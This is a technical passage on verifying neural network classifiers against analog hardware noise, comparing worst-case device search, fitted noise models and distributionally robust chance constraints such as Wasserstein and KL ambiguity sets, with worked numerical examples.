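*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) presents Webb and colleagues' measure as more informative than ordinary verification, which determines only whether a failure exists. The measure gives the probability of a failure, which is zero if none exists. But even an exact probability leaves out how severe the failure is. It is the same whether the rare chip that changes the answer scores the runner-up only slightly above the original answer or gives a confident wrong answer to almost every input.

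In *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) study the gap between frequency and size. They simulated an optical processor, which computes with light, inside neural networks that predict physical quantities such as fluid flow and the pressure in a heat exchanger. Each network had four optical layers with eight tolerances per layer, including those for mask alignment, lens focus and crosstalk between pixels. A device was within specification if all 32 values were within their tolerances.

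They trained 120 models across four tasks, six training methods and five random seeds. For each model they drew 1,000 devices uniformly from the tolerance ranges, then used several optimization methods to search for the device with the largest error. They used one part of the test data for the search and the other part for the comparison.

In every model, the device found by the search had a larger error than any of the 1,000 random devices. Its error was 1.08 to 3.10 times the largest error among the first 200 random devices, with a median of 1.79. The search used 16,256 evaluations, so Roy and colleagues gave random sampling the same number on 24 models. The search's error was still 1.21 to 2.26 times the largest random error.

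For each model, none of the 1,000 random devices reached the error found by search, so the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval gives an upper limit of 0.37% on the probability of drawing a device that does. The group also tested 100,000 random devices for one model per task, and again none reached that error, which lowered the limit to 0.0037%. Even in this larger sample, the largest error was only 0.47 to 0.68 times the one found by search, so the sample maximum still badly underestimated the worst error.

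The difference can matter to an engineer who sets a 1% limit on the error in average pressure. In 11 heat-exchanger models, all 1,000 random devices stayed within that limit, but the device found by searching for the largest error exceeded it. Testing the most degraded devices would not have been enough either, because for many models the worst device found had the sharpest crosstalk setting and nearly perfect mask alignment. The network may have learned to compensate for imperfections that this device lacked.

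Roy and colleagues obtained all of these results in simulation. The tolerances are representative values, not measurements, and the probability limits hold only if real devices are spread uniformly over the tolerance ranges. The main comparison used one fixed set of random pixel errors, but with 20 fresh sets, the average error of the device found by the search still exceeded the maximum over 200 random devices in 116 of the 120 models. The most important limitation for decisions is that the study measured errors in predicted quantities, not changes of class, and a classifier's answer stays the same when the error triples if the margin is large enough.

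### Fitted tails

One can estimate the worst case with less work by fitting a curve to the largest sampled errors and extending it. Extreme-value theory suggests the generalized Pareto distribution for errors above a high threshold. Depending on its fitted shape, this distribution either has no upper limit or ends at a finite value, which one might take for the largest possible error.

Roy and colleagues fitted such tails to their 100,000 devices. For two of the four tasks, the tail fitted to the top 1% of errors ended below an error that the search had reached, which implied that a device the group had already found was impossible. The data do not justify treating the endpoint as a physical limit, because the fit describes random samples and the worst device may lie far outside the region they cover.

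Something similar happened with robustness to altered inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a score based on extreme-value theory that estimates the smallest input change that alters a network's answer. Webb and colleagues cite evidence that this estimate is often too high, since attackers had already altered answers with smaller changes.

Roy and colleagues give a rough formula for the gap. If D independent, uniform errors contribute equally and add up, the worst device exceeds the average error by about

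√( 3D / (2 ln N) )

times as much as the largest of N random devices does. For 32 tolerances and 200 devices, this is 3.0. For the 262,144 weights of a crossbar array and 100,000 devices, it would be about 185. The group offers the formula only as intuition, and several of its own results exceed it. But it explains why more sampling helps so little, since N enters only through the square root of its logarithm.

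### The worst memory chip

In 2022 Yan, Hu and Shi had already searched for the worst device in compute-in-memory hardware. They let each weight differ from its target by at most 0.03, a bound that they derived from the controller's programming tolerance. Accuracy changes in jumps, so they replaced it with a smooth penalty based on the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival, then used gradient descent to find one set of weight errors that lowered accuracy over the whole test set. (The penalty as printed appears to have its sign reversed, since minimizing it would make the answers more accurate.)

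The table shows the accuracy without errors, the lowest accuracy among 100,000 random devices, and the lowest that each of two searches found. The weight attack is an earlier method from security research.

| Network and dataset | No errors | Worst random device | Weight attack | Search by Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.12% | 97.34% | 13.44% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 10.00% | 4.27% |
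| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 10.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.50% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The worst LeNet's average confidence was 0.90 on the digits it got wrong and 0.47 on those it got right, so the abstention thresholds described earlier would probably miss most of its errors.

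Tighter programming helps, but keeping worst-case accuracy within five percentage points of the noise-free value required a much smaller weight bound, down from 0.03 to 0.009 for LeNet, 0.003 for ConvNet and 0.005 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training against worst-case errors raised LeNet's worst-case accuracy to 98%, but ResNet-18 reached only 35% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Are such devices too rare to matter?

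A year later, all three authors helped write a response to their own result. In *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023) put the probability of the worst case below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and argue that engineers can safely ignore it under ordinary natural conditions.

They don't derive the number, but it is easy to believe if the errors are independent, as both papers assume. A symmetric error has the harmful sign half the time. If the collapse needs the errors in 333 particular weights to have the harmful sign, its probability is 2⁻³³³, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and these networks have far more weights than that.

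Bad devices aren't necessarily as rare as the worst device, however. In a sample of only 100,000 random devices, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 65% to 25% on one of them. The difference between a bad device and the worst one is even greater for a single decision, because a device needs to move only one margin below zero to change it.

Yan, Qin and colleagues propose to measure the k-th percentile of accuracy, which only k% of devices fall below. This is much closer to a chance constraint than the worst case is, but it concerns average accuracy rather than a particular input. They estimate it by sorting simulated accuracies, and describe about 300 simulations as common practice. For k = 1, the estimate from 300 simulations is the third-lowest accuracy. More than 1% of devices would fall below this estimate in 42% of such experiments, so it needs a confidence limit to be a guarantee.

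The argument from rarity fails when errors have a shared cause, such as a temperature change or a faulty converter. Suppose a device is dangerous when every tolerance is in the worst fifth of its range. With 32 independent tolerances, the probability of a dangerous device is 0.2³², or about 4 × 10⁻²³. If the four layers share the same eight values, it is 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000. Roy and colleagues tested shared values. The largest error found by random testing rose on most of the models, and the ratio of the error found by search to the random error fell to between 1.07 and 1.44. Random testing looked more adequate because near-worst devices were less rare.

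A probabilistic guarantee can also fail when somebody chooses the device, depending on how much control they have. If 0.1% of chips change a decision, a supplier looking for such a chip has a 99% chance of finding one among 5,000. Picking the worst of N chips raises the probability of a bad one by at most a factor of N, so if that probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per chip, no supplier could find one in stock. Someone who can write the weights can create a bad chip directly. Other attackers have partial control. *PHANTOM* (Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues, 2026) studies power-hammering attacks on ReRAM accelerators that several users share. Webb and colleagues warn that their probabilities may be the wrong measure against an effective adversary, who needs only one failure.

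Roy and colleagues argue that even without an attacker, rarity is not a good reason to leave errors out of a guarantee. They say that a finished device has fixed errors whose values are unknown rather than random, so a specification meant as a guarantee must cover every device it admits. This argument is persuasive when only the tolerance range is known. If measurements show how often different errors occur, a chance constraint has a clear meaning for the next chip produced, and requiring a guarantee for the worst case could rule out nearly all analog hardware.

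For errors that stay fixed after programming, Yan, Hu and Shi suggest testing every chip instead of a random sample. Testing each chip on the inputs that matter catches a bad one, however rare it is and whatever caused the fault. But read noise can still change the chip's answer on the next run, and drift can change it after the test.

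## When the noise model is fitted to measurements

Counting changed decisions on real chips requires no noise model, but most of the experiments described so far drew their errors from a formula fitted to measurements. If the formula is wrong, simulating more devices won't correct it.

The earlier decision, whose mean margin is three standard deviations above zero, has a change probability of 0.135% under the fitted model. If the true spread of the margin is 10% larger than the fitted one, the true change probability is about 0.32%. An engineer who simulates ten million devices from the fitted model gets an upper limit of 0.137% at β = 5%, which is below the true probability. The 5% accounts only for random error in the simulated draws, not for error in the fitted model. After about 400 devices, the standard error of the estimate is as small as the gap between 0.135% and 0.32%. Nearly all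 the remaining simulations make the estimate more precise without correcting the error from the fitted model.

### From measurements to a formula

Larsh, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors*, had unusually plentiful data. Their devices are memristors made from a thin film of ruthenium-based molecules. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore had measured 3,000 of them at 25 conductance levels each, 75,000 measurements in all. Larsh and colleagues turned these and other published data into a simulator with random errors of three kinds:

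- Read noise is normal, and its standard deviation rises from 27 nanosiemens (nS) at the lowest conductance to 81 nS at the highest.
- Each programming pulse changes the conductance by a normally distributed step, with a mean of 359 nS and a standard deviation of 32 nS over 2,000 programming cycles.
- Each device has a fixed offset, with a standard deviation of 107 nS. The simulator draws it from a table of 102 measured quantiles (the values below which given shares of the offsets fall), because the group considers a normal distribution too thin in the tails.

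The figure of 75,000 probably overstates the evidence about the offsets. The simulator gives each device one offset for all conductance levels. If real devices behave this way, the 25 measurements of each device largely repeat the same offset, and the data contain closer to 3,000 independent offsets.

Larsh and colleagues trained a small digit classifier in the simulator with all three errors switched on. It reached 95.3% accuracy, close to the digital version's 96.1%, and they conclude that 14-bit precision survives realistic hardware noise. They call the training "hardware-in-the-loop", but the hardware was simulated, so the result can't show whether the noise model is right.

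Other groups simplify their noise models more. Luquin and colleagues recorded the current through phase-change cells and built a simulation that reproduced its 1/f noise. The simulation was too slow for whole networks, so they replaced it with a table of standard deviations for normally distributed noise, and then with a formula that uses the average read time of a batch of inputs. They checked each step by comparing the typical size of the error in a column's output. This is a sensible test for predicting accuracy but a weak one for errors that occur once in a thousand reads. IBM's ReRAM model fits drift at one conductance, 50 µS, and applies the result to every level from 8 to 90 µS, because the measured drift did not appear to depend on the level.

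### A spread that is slightly too small

The same 10% error in the spread matters more when the margin is larger:

| Mean margin, in fitted standard deviations | Change probability under the fitted model | True value if the spread is 10% larger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.32% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.014% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 25 |

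Claims about the smallest risks are therefore the most sensitive to errors in the estimated spread. Claiming that a decision changes on one device in a billion requires a far more accurate estimate than claiming that it changes on one in a hundred.

The standard deviation estimated from n independent, normally distributed values has a relative error of about 1/√(2n), which is 10% for 50 values and 1.3% for 3,000. So 3,000 devices would be enough if sampling were the only source of error. But Larsh and colleagues also cite measurements of 4,096 devices of the same type, in which the offsets had a standard deviation of 74 nS instead of 107 nS. They use the larger value to be cautious. If an engineer used 74 nS when 107 nS was correct, and the offsets caused all the variation in the margin, a margin thought to equal three standard deviations would equal only about 2.1. The decision would then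 change on about 2% of devices, roughly 15 times as many as predicted.

Errors in the estimated spread don't average out either. The change probability is 0.043% if the true spread is 10% smaller than the fitted one and 0.32% if it is 10% larger. The average of the two is about 0.18%, compared with 0.135% when the fitted spread is correct.

Statisticians have found the same bias in weather forecasting. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, simulated many sets of weather records and fitted each by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. New extremes exceeded the predicted levels more often than they should have. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) explains that inserting the best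 estimates into the formula ignores the uncertainty in those estimates, so the predicted distribution is usually too narrow. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty*, make a similar point about safety thresholds in insurance and infrastructure, which are the same kind of threshold as a decision margin.

### Errors that the cells share

Most noise models draw the error of each cell independently. Suppose instead that every pair of weight errors has a correlation ρ, and each error has standard deviation s. If aᵢ is the rate at which the margin changes with weight i, then for small errors

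variance of the margin = s²·[ (1 − ρ)·Σaᵢ² + ρ·(Σaᵢ)² ]

Suppose 10,000 weights contribute equally and in the same direction, so every aᵢ is 1. With ρ = 0, the variance is 10,000s². With ρ = 0.001, it is almost 11 times as large, so the spread of the margin grows by a factor of 3.3. A margin of three standard deviations at ρ = 0 is therefore only 0.9 standard deviations at ρ = 0.001, and the change probability rises from 0.135% to about 18%.

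A correlation of 0.001 between cell errors is too small to notice by comparing two cells. Measuring more cells on the same chip doesn't help, because an error they all share looks like a small constant offset. The engineer can detect the correlation by averaging the errors of 10,000 cells on each of several chips. The variance of these averages between chips is 11 times what it would be if the errors were independent, and a standard statistical test on five chips detects this with 93% probability.

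An error in the estimated mean affects all the weights in the same way. If the engineer measures n cells, the estimate of the mean error is typically off by s/√n. If d weights contribute equally to the margin, this shifts the margin by √(d/n) times its standard deviation. For 10,000 weights and 3,000 measured cells, the shift is 1.8 standard deviations. A shift of that size in the unfavourable direction would alone raise the change probability from 0.135% to 12%.

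These are nearly worst cases. In real networks, some weights push the margin up and others push it down, so a shared error partly cancels, as in the eight-weight network. Larsh and colleagues note that representing each weight as the difference between two conductances also helps, because the subtraction removes any offset common to both. But if the aᵢ for a decision have a large sum, even a small correlation is dangerous.

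The offsets in the molecular devices may also be correlated. Larsh and colleagues attribute them partly to film thickness, which varies by about 2 nm around 60 nm across an array. Film thickness usually changes gradually, so neighbouring devices should have similar offsets, yet the simulator draws them independently. The offsets are tiny compared with the conductance range of 5.9 millisiemens, so even correlated offsets might do little harm. The simulator's formula for conductance against pulse count may matter more, because it differs from the measured curve by 36 µS on average, over 300 times the spread of the offsets. A system that programmed its weights by counting pulses, without checking the result, would make much the same error on every device.

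Voltage loss in the wires is another error with a common cause, and independent noise represents it poorly. In simulations, Luquin and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and ALBERT, with independent Gaussian noise on the weights, which made them resilient to read noise and converter rounding. But their accuracy on a two-way classification task fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing, as wire resistance increased. The models became much more resilient when the group measured the average loss at each output in advance and corrected for it.

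### Tails and stuck cells

A normal distribution can match the mean and spread of the data exactly and still give the wrong probability for rare values. Suppose the margin follows a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, scaled to have the same mean and standard deviation as before. The change probability is then 0.59% instead of 0.135%. If the mean is five standard deviations, the change probability is 0.066%, about 2,300 times what the normal distribution gives.

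A heavy tail is hard to recognise in the molecular data. Larsh and colleagues argue that a normal distribution severely underestimates the frequency of large offsets. Their most extreme offsets are −481 nS and +434 nS, which are 4.5 standard deviations below zero and 4.0 above. Among 75,000 independent normal draws, a value at least 4.5 standard deviations from the mean would appear with a probability of about 40%, so the range alone would be no evidence of a heavy tail. Among 3,000 draws, the probability is only 2%. The argument therefore depends on how strongly the 25 measurements of each device are correlated. The quantile table can never produce an offset larger than the largest one measured.

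Moderately heavy tails in single cells often matter little, because the sum of 10,000 small independent contributions is close to normal. Errors large enough to change the decision on their own are more dangerous. Stuck cells can cause such errors, and typically about 0.5% of cells are stuck, according to the memristor study described earlier. If the decision changes whenever one particular cell is stuck, the probability of a change is at least 0.5%, no matter how many standard deviations wide the margin is. With ten such cells, this minimum is nearly 5%.

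A normal fit does not reveal this floor. Suppose 0.5% of cells are stuck at an error of −10 standard deviations. Including them in the fit raises the fitted spread by 22%, but the probability of such an error under the fitted curve is still only 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 0.5%. If the engineer discards them as defective before fitting, the model omits them entirely. The engineer can bound the floor only by counting stuck cells. By the rule for zero changes, finding none among n cells still allows a rate of up to about 3/n at β = 5%, so ruling out a floor of one in a million requires testing about three million cells and finding none stuck.

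### Repairs when the form is right

If the noise distribution has the right form and only its parameters are uncertain, a two-stage certificate can account for the uncertainty. The first stage constructs a confidence region, a set of parameter values that contains the true ones with probability 1 − β₁. The second stage certifies the decision at the worst parameters in that region. If the second stage fails with probability β₂, the union bound limits the total failure probability to β₁ + β₂.

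Suppose the engineer measures 300 cells whose errors are independent and normal with a mean of exactly zero, and the margin is linear. At β₁ = 5%, the true standard deviation is at most 7.2% above the measured one. At that limit, a margin of three measured standard deviations equals 2.80 true ones, and the probability that the decision changes is 0.26%.

For a nonlinear network, the second stage can simulate devices with the enlarged spread. If about 260 of 100,000 simulated devices change the decision, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit at β₂ = 10⁻⁶ is 0.34%. Simulating devices is easier than measuring them, so it makes sense to assign nearly all the failure probability to β₁. Finding the worst parameters is difficult. More noise usually makes a stable decision less stable, but nobody has proved this for deep networks, and a search over several parameters can miss the worst combination.

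Two other repairs use the margin itself, measured for one input on real devices. They need no model of the weight errors but assume that the margins are independent and normally distributed. Let m̄ be the average of n measured margins and s their standard deviation. A normal tolerance factor is the number k for which the rule

m̄ − k·s > 0

issues a false certificate with probability at most β. For ε = 1% and β = 5%, k is 3.98 with ten devices, 3.06 with 30 and 2.68 with 100. If the engineer knew the mean and spread exactly, 2.33 would do. Ten margins with an average three sample standard deviations above zero therefore can't certify the decision at ε = 1%, but 100 such margins can. Counting would need 299 devices without a change.

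The Bayesian predictive distribution gives the probability that the next device changes the decision, averaged over the parameter values that remain plausible after the measurements. With the usual prior for a normal distribution, which treats all means and all orders of magnitude of the spread alike, the quantity

(next margin − m̄) / ( s·√(1 + 1/n) )

follows a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the ten margins, the result is 0.9%, seven times the 0.135% obtained by inserting m̄ and s into the normal formula. If the average were five sample standard deviations above zero, it would be 0.05%, nearly 1,800 times the simple estimate.

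This prior belongs to the kind that Jewson and colleagues call calibrating. If many engineers each measured ten devices and then an eleventh, the eleventh margin would fall more than three sample standard deviations below the average in 0.9% of cases, whatever the true mean and spread. The ten margins then give these results:

| Method | Change probability | Failure probability β | What it assumes about the margins |
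|---|---|---|---|
| Insert m̄ and s | 0.135% | None stated | Normal, with exactly this mean and spread |
| Predictive distribution | 0.9% | Averaged into the result | Normal and independent, with the stated prior |
| Tolerance factor | At most 4.4% | 5% | Normal and independent |
| Counting, no changes | At most 26% | 5% | Independent |

The 0.9% is a reasonable probability to use for the next device, but only the 4.4% gives a limit on how far these particular ten measurements might mislead us.

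None of the repairs protects against assuming the wrong form for the distribution. If 0.5% of chips have a stuck cell that changes the decision, a random sample of ten chips will include none of them 95% of the time, and the measured margins can look normal. Without assuming a known form, a guarantee must hold for every distribution in a set around the estimate. All of these methods, counting included, assume that deployed devices come from the same distribution as the measured ones.

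### What to measure next

A parameter deserves more measurement if its value is uncertain and the change probability is sensitive to it. *A general framework for probabilistic sensitivity analysis with respect to distribution parameters* (2022) measures this sensitivity with the gradient of the failure probability, which is the rate at which that probability changes with each parameter. If the margin is normally distributed with a mean three standard deviations above zero, a 1% increase in the standard deviation raises the change probability by about 10%. If the mean is five standard deviations above zero, the same increase raises it by about 26%. Multiplying each rate by the parameter's standard error shows which parameter's uncertainty affects the change probability most.

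*Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation* (2013) reuses one random sample for both the original and the altered distribution, which saves computation. The reuse relies on importance weights, so it fails if a small change affects every cell in a large array. It is safer to keep the random draws, enlarge them all by 1% and run the network again.

In the example with 10,000 equal contributions, a correlation of only 0.0001 doubles the variance of the margin and raises the change probability from 0.135% to 1.7%. An error in the spread would have to reach 41% to have the same effect. Measuring the correlation therefore takes priority, and an engineer with a fixed budget should measure fewer cells on more chips. Detecting stuck cells instead requires a quick pass-or-fail test on as many cells as possible.

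The weights also differ in importance. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) measured this with first-order Sobol' indices in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*. A weight's index is the share of the output's variance that the weight's error explains on its own, excluding interactions with other errors. Their method sorts simulated devices into bins by the value of one weight. If the output varies much less within the bins than overall, that weight matters. The method reuses the same simulations for every weight. Random noise in the estimates gives unimportant weights small positive or negative indices, so the group estimated the size of this noise from the negative values and kept only indices at least four times that size.

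They simulated two networks with programming error only. The first detects bright spots in small satellite images. Of its 10,696 weights, 209 passed the threshold, and the ten largest indices added up to 0.52. The second, a ResNet-14 classifier for CIFAR-10, dropped from 88.9% accuracy to about 68% with the noise. Only 1,205 of its 174,128 weights passed, and they explained about 28% of the variance. The group attributes much of the remainder to interactions. Most of the important weights were in the second layer.

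Suppose ten weights caused 52% of the variance of the margin in the running example. The engineer could read those ten cells repeatedly on each chip and calculate how their programming errors affect the margin. On a chip where the ten errors cancel, the margin is 4.3 times the remaining standard deviation, and the probability that the decision changes falls below 0.001%. On a chip where the errors reduce the margin, the engineer can reprogram the cells.

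The published indices can't supply such a list for a single decision, because they describe the average output over 5,000 images in one network and the accuracy over 1,000 images in the other. If the errors are small and independent, the index of weight i for one decision's margin is approximately

aᵢ²σᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²σⱼ²

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that weight's error. Backpropagation supplies the aᵢ, so this takes one pass instead of the 50,000 simulated devices that Portone and colleagues used for the satellite network. Sometimes there is no short list. In the eight-weight network with equal errors, five of the weights each account for 16% of the variance, so an engineer would have to measure most of the network.

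## Guarantees that hold for every distribution near the estimate

When the form of the noise distribution is unknown, an engineer can ask for a guarantee that covers every distribution the measurements leave plausible. These distributions make up an ambiguity set 𝒫, and the requirement becomes

P( m(ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≤ ε for every distribution P in 𝒫

This is a distributionally robust chance constraint. If 𝒫 contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β over the measurements, then a decision that passes has a certificate with failure probability β. A confidence region for the parameters of a normal distribution gives one such set, but it contains only normal distributions. The sets below also contain distributions of other shapes, so they require a larger margin.

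### Only the mean and the spread are known

Suppose the mean and standard deviation of the margin are known and nothing else is. If the mean is k standard deviations above zero, Cantelli's inequality gives

change probability ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

In the running example, k = 3 and the bound is 10%, which is 74 times the 0.135% given by the normal model. The margin would have to be about 27 standard deviations for the bound to fall to 0.135%. At ε = 1%, k must be at least 9.95, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution.

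No tighter bound holds without further assumptions, because one distribution attains this one. Its margin is exactly zero on 10% of devices and 3.33 standard deviations on the rest, so its mean is three standard deviations. Ordinary programming error would not produce this pattern, though a defect on a tenth of the chips could come close. If the margin's distribution has a single peak, the bound tightens to 4/(9(1 + k²)). This gives 4.4% for the running example, and reaching 0.135% requires a mean margin of 18 standard deviations.

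More data help little when the set of distributions is defined by moments. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) point out in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* that such a set does not shrink to a single distribution as the sample grows. The estimates of the mean and variance become more precise, but the set still contains every distribution with that mean and variance.

Cantelli's inequality also needs the true variance, which a small sample can badly underestimate if it misses a rare defect, as in the earlier example of chips with a stuck cell.

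### Passing the mean and covariance through a network

The calculation above starts from the margin. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, start from the noisy quantities themselves, which in their paper are the network's inputs. Let x be a vector of d such quantities with mean μ and covariance Σ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the ellipsoid

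(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ d/ε

contains x with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the shape of the distribution. It remains to prove that every point in the ellipsoid gives a safe output.

For that step, the method describes each ReLU exactly by three conditions on its input x and output y: y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy. It combines these conditions, with adjustable multipliers, into a single quadratic inequality, which loses some precision. A semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem whose unknowns include matrices, then finds the smallest ellipsoid guaranteed by this relaxation to contain all outputs.

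The experiment used random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, and two outputs. The input noise was Gaussian, so the paper did not test the version for unknown distributions.

Like the balls of weight errors described earlier, this ellipsoid is far too large for hardware. For the 262,144 independent errors of one crossbar array at ε = 1%, a linear margin would have to stay positive after a shift of 5,120 of its standard deviations. Applying Cantelli's inequality directly to the margin requires only 9.95 standard deviations.

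Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, replaces the probability of failure with the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level ε, which is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of cases. If the loss is minus the margin and ε = 1%, a CVaR of at most zero means that the 1% of devices with the lowest margins have a non-negative margin on average, so the decision can change on at most 1% of devices. Worst-case CVaR is the largest CVaR over the ambiguity set, which here contains all distributions with the given mean and covariance.

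For a linear margin, this stricter requirement leaves the condition unchanged at k ≥ √((1 − ε)/ε), or 9.95 at ε = 1%. Kishida also proves that the method gives the same input ellipsoid as Chebyshev's inequality if the shape of the ellipsoid is fixed in advance. Its advantage is that it can handle other shapes, such as polytopes.

The tests again concern noisy inputs. One network, a small controller, had two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The other classified 8 × 8 images of digits with 64 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and ten outputs, at ε = 20%. Kishida drew inputs from six distributions, all meant to have the mean and covariance of the images of a 6. The network never misclassified the normal or uniform samples, but it misclassified 5.7% of those from a heavy-tailed Student t distribution. For that distribution the average margin in the worst fifth was slightly negative, at −0.09.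 This doesn't contradict the theorem, which treats each rival class separately, whereas the −0.09 refers to the strongest rival in each sample. (The condition for classifiers, as printed, has its sign reversed, since it asks the chosen class to score below its rivals.)

### Divergence balls

Another kind of ambiguity set is a ball, which contains all distributions within a given distance of an estimate. The choice of distance measure affects how much the guarantee weakens when it must hold for every distribution in the ball.

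The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the change probability is p under the estimate, it is at most p + δ under any distribution within total variation distance δ of the estimate. Suppose a cell is stuck on 0.5% of chips, and the decision changes on all of those chips. Leaving this fault out of the noise model shifts the distribution of the margin by at most 0.5% in total variation distance, so the change probability in the running example is at most 0.14% + 0.5% = 0.64%.

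The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from the estimate is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio of their densities. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. In a ball of radius κ, the largest change probability is the q above p that solves

q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = κ

If the true spread of a normal margin is 10% larger than the estimate, the divergence is 0.0097 nats. A ball just large enough to include this error raises the change probability in the running example from 0.135% to a worst case of 0.91%, although the error itself raises it only to 0.32%. Chen and colleagues cite a result of Hu and Hong that the robust requirement is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint under the estimate with a lower risk level. For this ball, a decision satisfies ε = 1% if its estimated change probability is at most 0.165%.

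These figures are for a ball around the margin's distribution. A ball around the distribution of the weights would be too large to be useful, because the divergences of independent errors add up. If a million independent, normally distributed weight errors all have a spread 1% larger than estimated, each contributes 0.0001 nats, for a total of about 100. The margin's spread also grows by just 1%, which raises the change probability from 0.135% to 0.149%. But a ball of 100 nats allows any change probability up to 100% for this decision, and certifying ε = 1% with it would require an estimated change probability below 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰.

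KL balls also fail when the estimate puts equal probability on each measured device. As Chen and colleagues note, every distribution in such a ball assigns zero probability to anything outside the sample. If none of 1,000 measured devices changes the decision, every distribution in the ball assigns zero probability to a changed decision, however large the radius.

### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it accounts for how far apart the values are. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of sand, the distance is the smallest average distance one must move the sand to turn one pile into the other. A ball of radius R around the sample therefore includes distributions with values that nobody has measured.

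Chen and colleagues prove a simple test for such balls. For each of n measured devices, compute the distance to the unsafe set, here the set of margins at or below zero. The distance is the margin itself, or zero if the margin is negative. Put the distances in increasing order. The decision satisfies the robust chance constraint exactly when

(dist₁ + dist₂ + … + dist_{εn}) / n ≥ R

The left side is the cost of moving the most fragile fraction ε of devices to the edge of the unsafe set. If that cost is at least R, the probability that the decision changes is at most ε for every distribution in the ball.

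Suppose an engineer measures 1,000 devices and sets R to one standard deviation of the margin divided by √1,000, or 0.032 standard deviations. At ε = 1%, the ten smallest margins must sum to at least 31.6 standard deviations, an average of 3.16. Among 1,000 normally distributed margins, the ten smallest lie on average 2.64 standard deviations below the mean. The mean must therefore be at least about 5.8 standard deviations, whereas 2.33 would be enough if the distribution were known to be normal. The running example fails this test because its change probability can be as high as 3.8% within the ball.

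With the same rule for R, larger samples give:

| Devices measured | Mean margin needed at ε = 1%, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 |

The ball requires a large mean margin because it limits only the average distance moved. Shifting every device slightly counts the same as shifting 1% of devices 100 times as far. One remedy is to penalize long moves by using the p-Wasserstein distance with p greater than 1, which averages the p-th power of the distance moved and then takes the p-th root. Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros (2018) derive a test for this distance in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*. For p = 2, the sum of the squares of the ten smallest margins, divided by 1,000, must be at least R². With the same R, the mean margin now has to be only about 2.9 standard deviations. But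 the ball then excludes many distributions in which a few devices are far off. For instance, moving 0.5% of devices by ten standard deviations is a distance of 0.05 for p = 1 but 0.71 for p = 2.

A fair comparison gives every set the same job. The next table starts from a normal margin and makes each set just large enough to include a spread 10% larger than estimated:

| Ambiguity set | Largest change probability in the running example | Mean margin needed at ε = 1%, in standard deviations |
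|---|---|---|
| Normal distributions only | 0.32% | 2.6 |
| KL ball | 0.91% | 2.9 |
| Wasserstein ball, p = 2 | 2.1% | 3.6 |
| Total variation ball | 4.7% | No margin is enough |
| Wasserstein ball, p = 1 | 7.2% | 10.6 |
| Any shape with the same mean | 12% | 10.9 |

The ordinary Wasserstein ball does little better here than assuming nothing about the distribution's shape. It is a poor choice if the only concern is a small error in the estimated spread, and makes more sense if a few devices might behave quite differently from the rest.

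### A ball over the weights or over the margin

In general, the Wasserstein distance between a sample of n points and the d-dimensional distribution it came from shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d). According to Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti (2026), in *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance*, this rate is unavoidable when nothing is known about the distribution. At this rate, halving the distance in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many points.

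Sampling devices cannot give a useful guarantee for a crossbar array. If the 262,144 errors are independent with standard deviation s, two devices typically lie about 724s apart, and even the closest of 1,000 measured devices is hardly nearer to a new one. With a linear margin whose mean is 5.8 standard deviations, the average device lies only 5.8s from the unsafe set. A ball large enough to contain the true distribution of the weights would therefore also contain distributions in which every device's decision changes.

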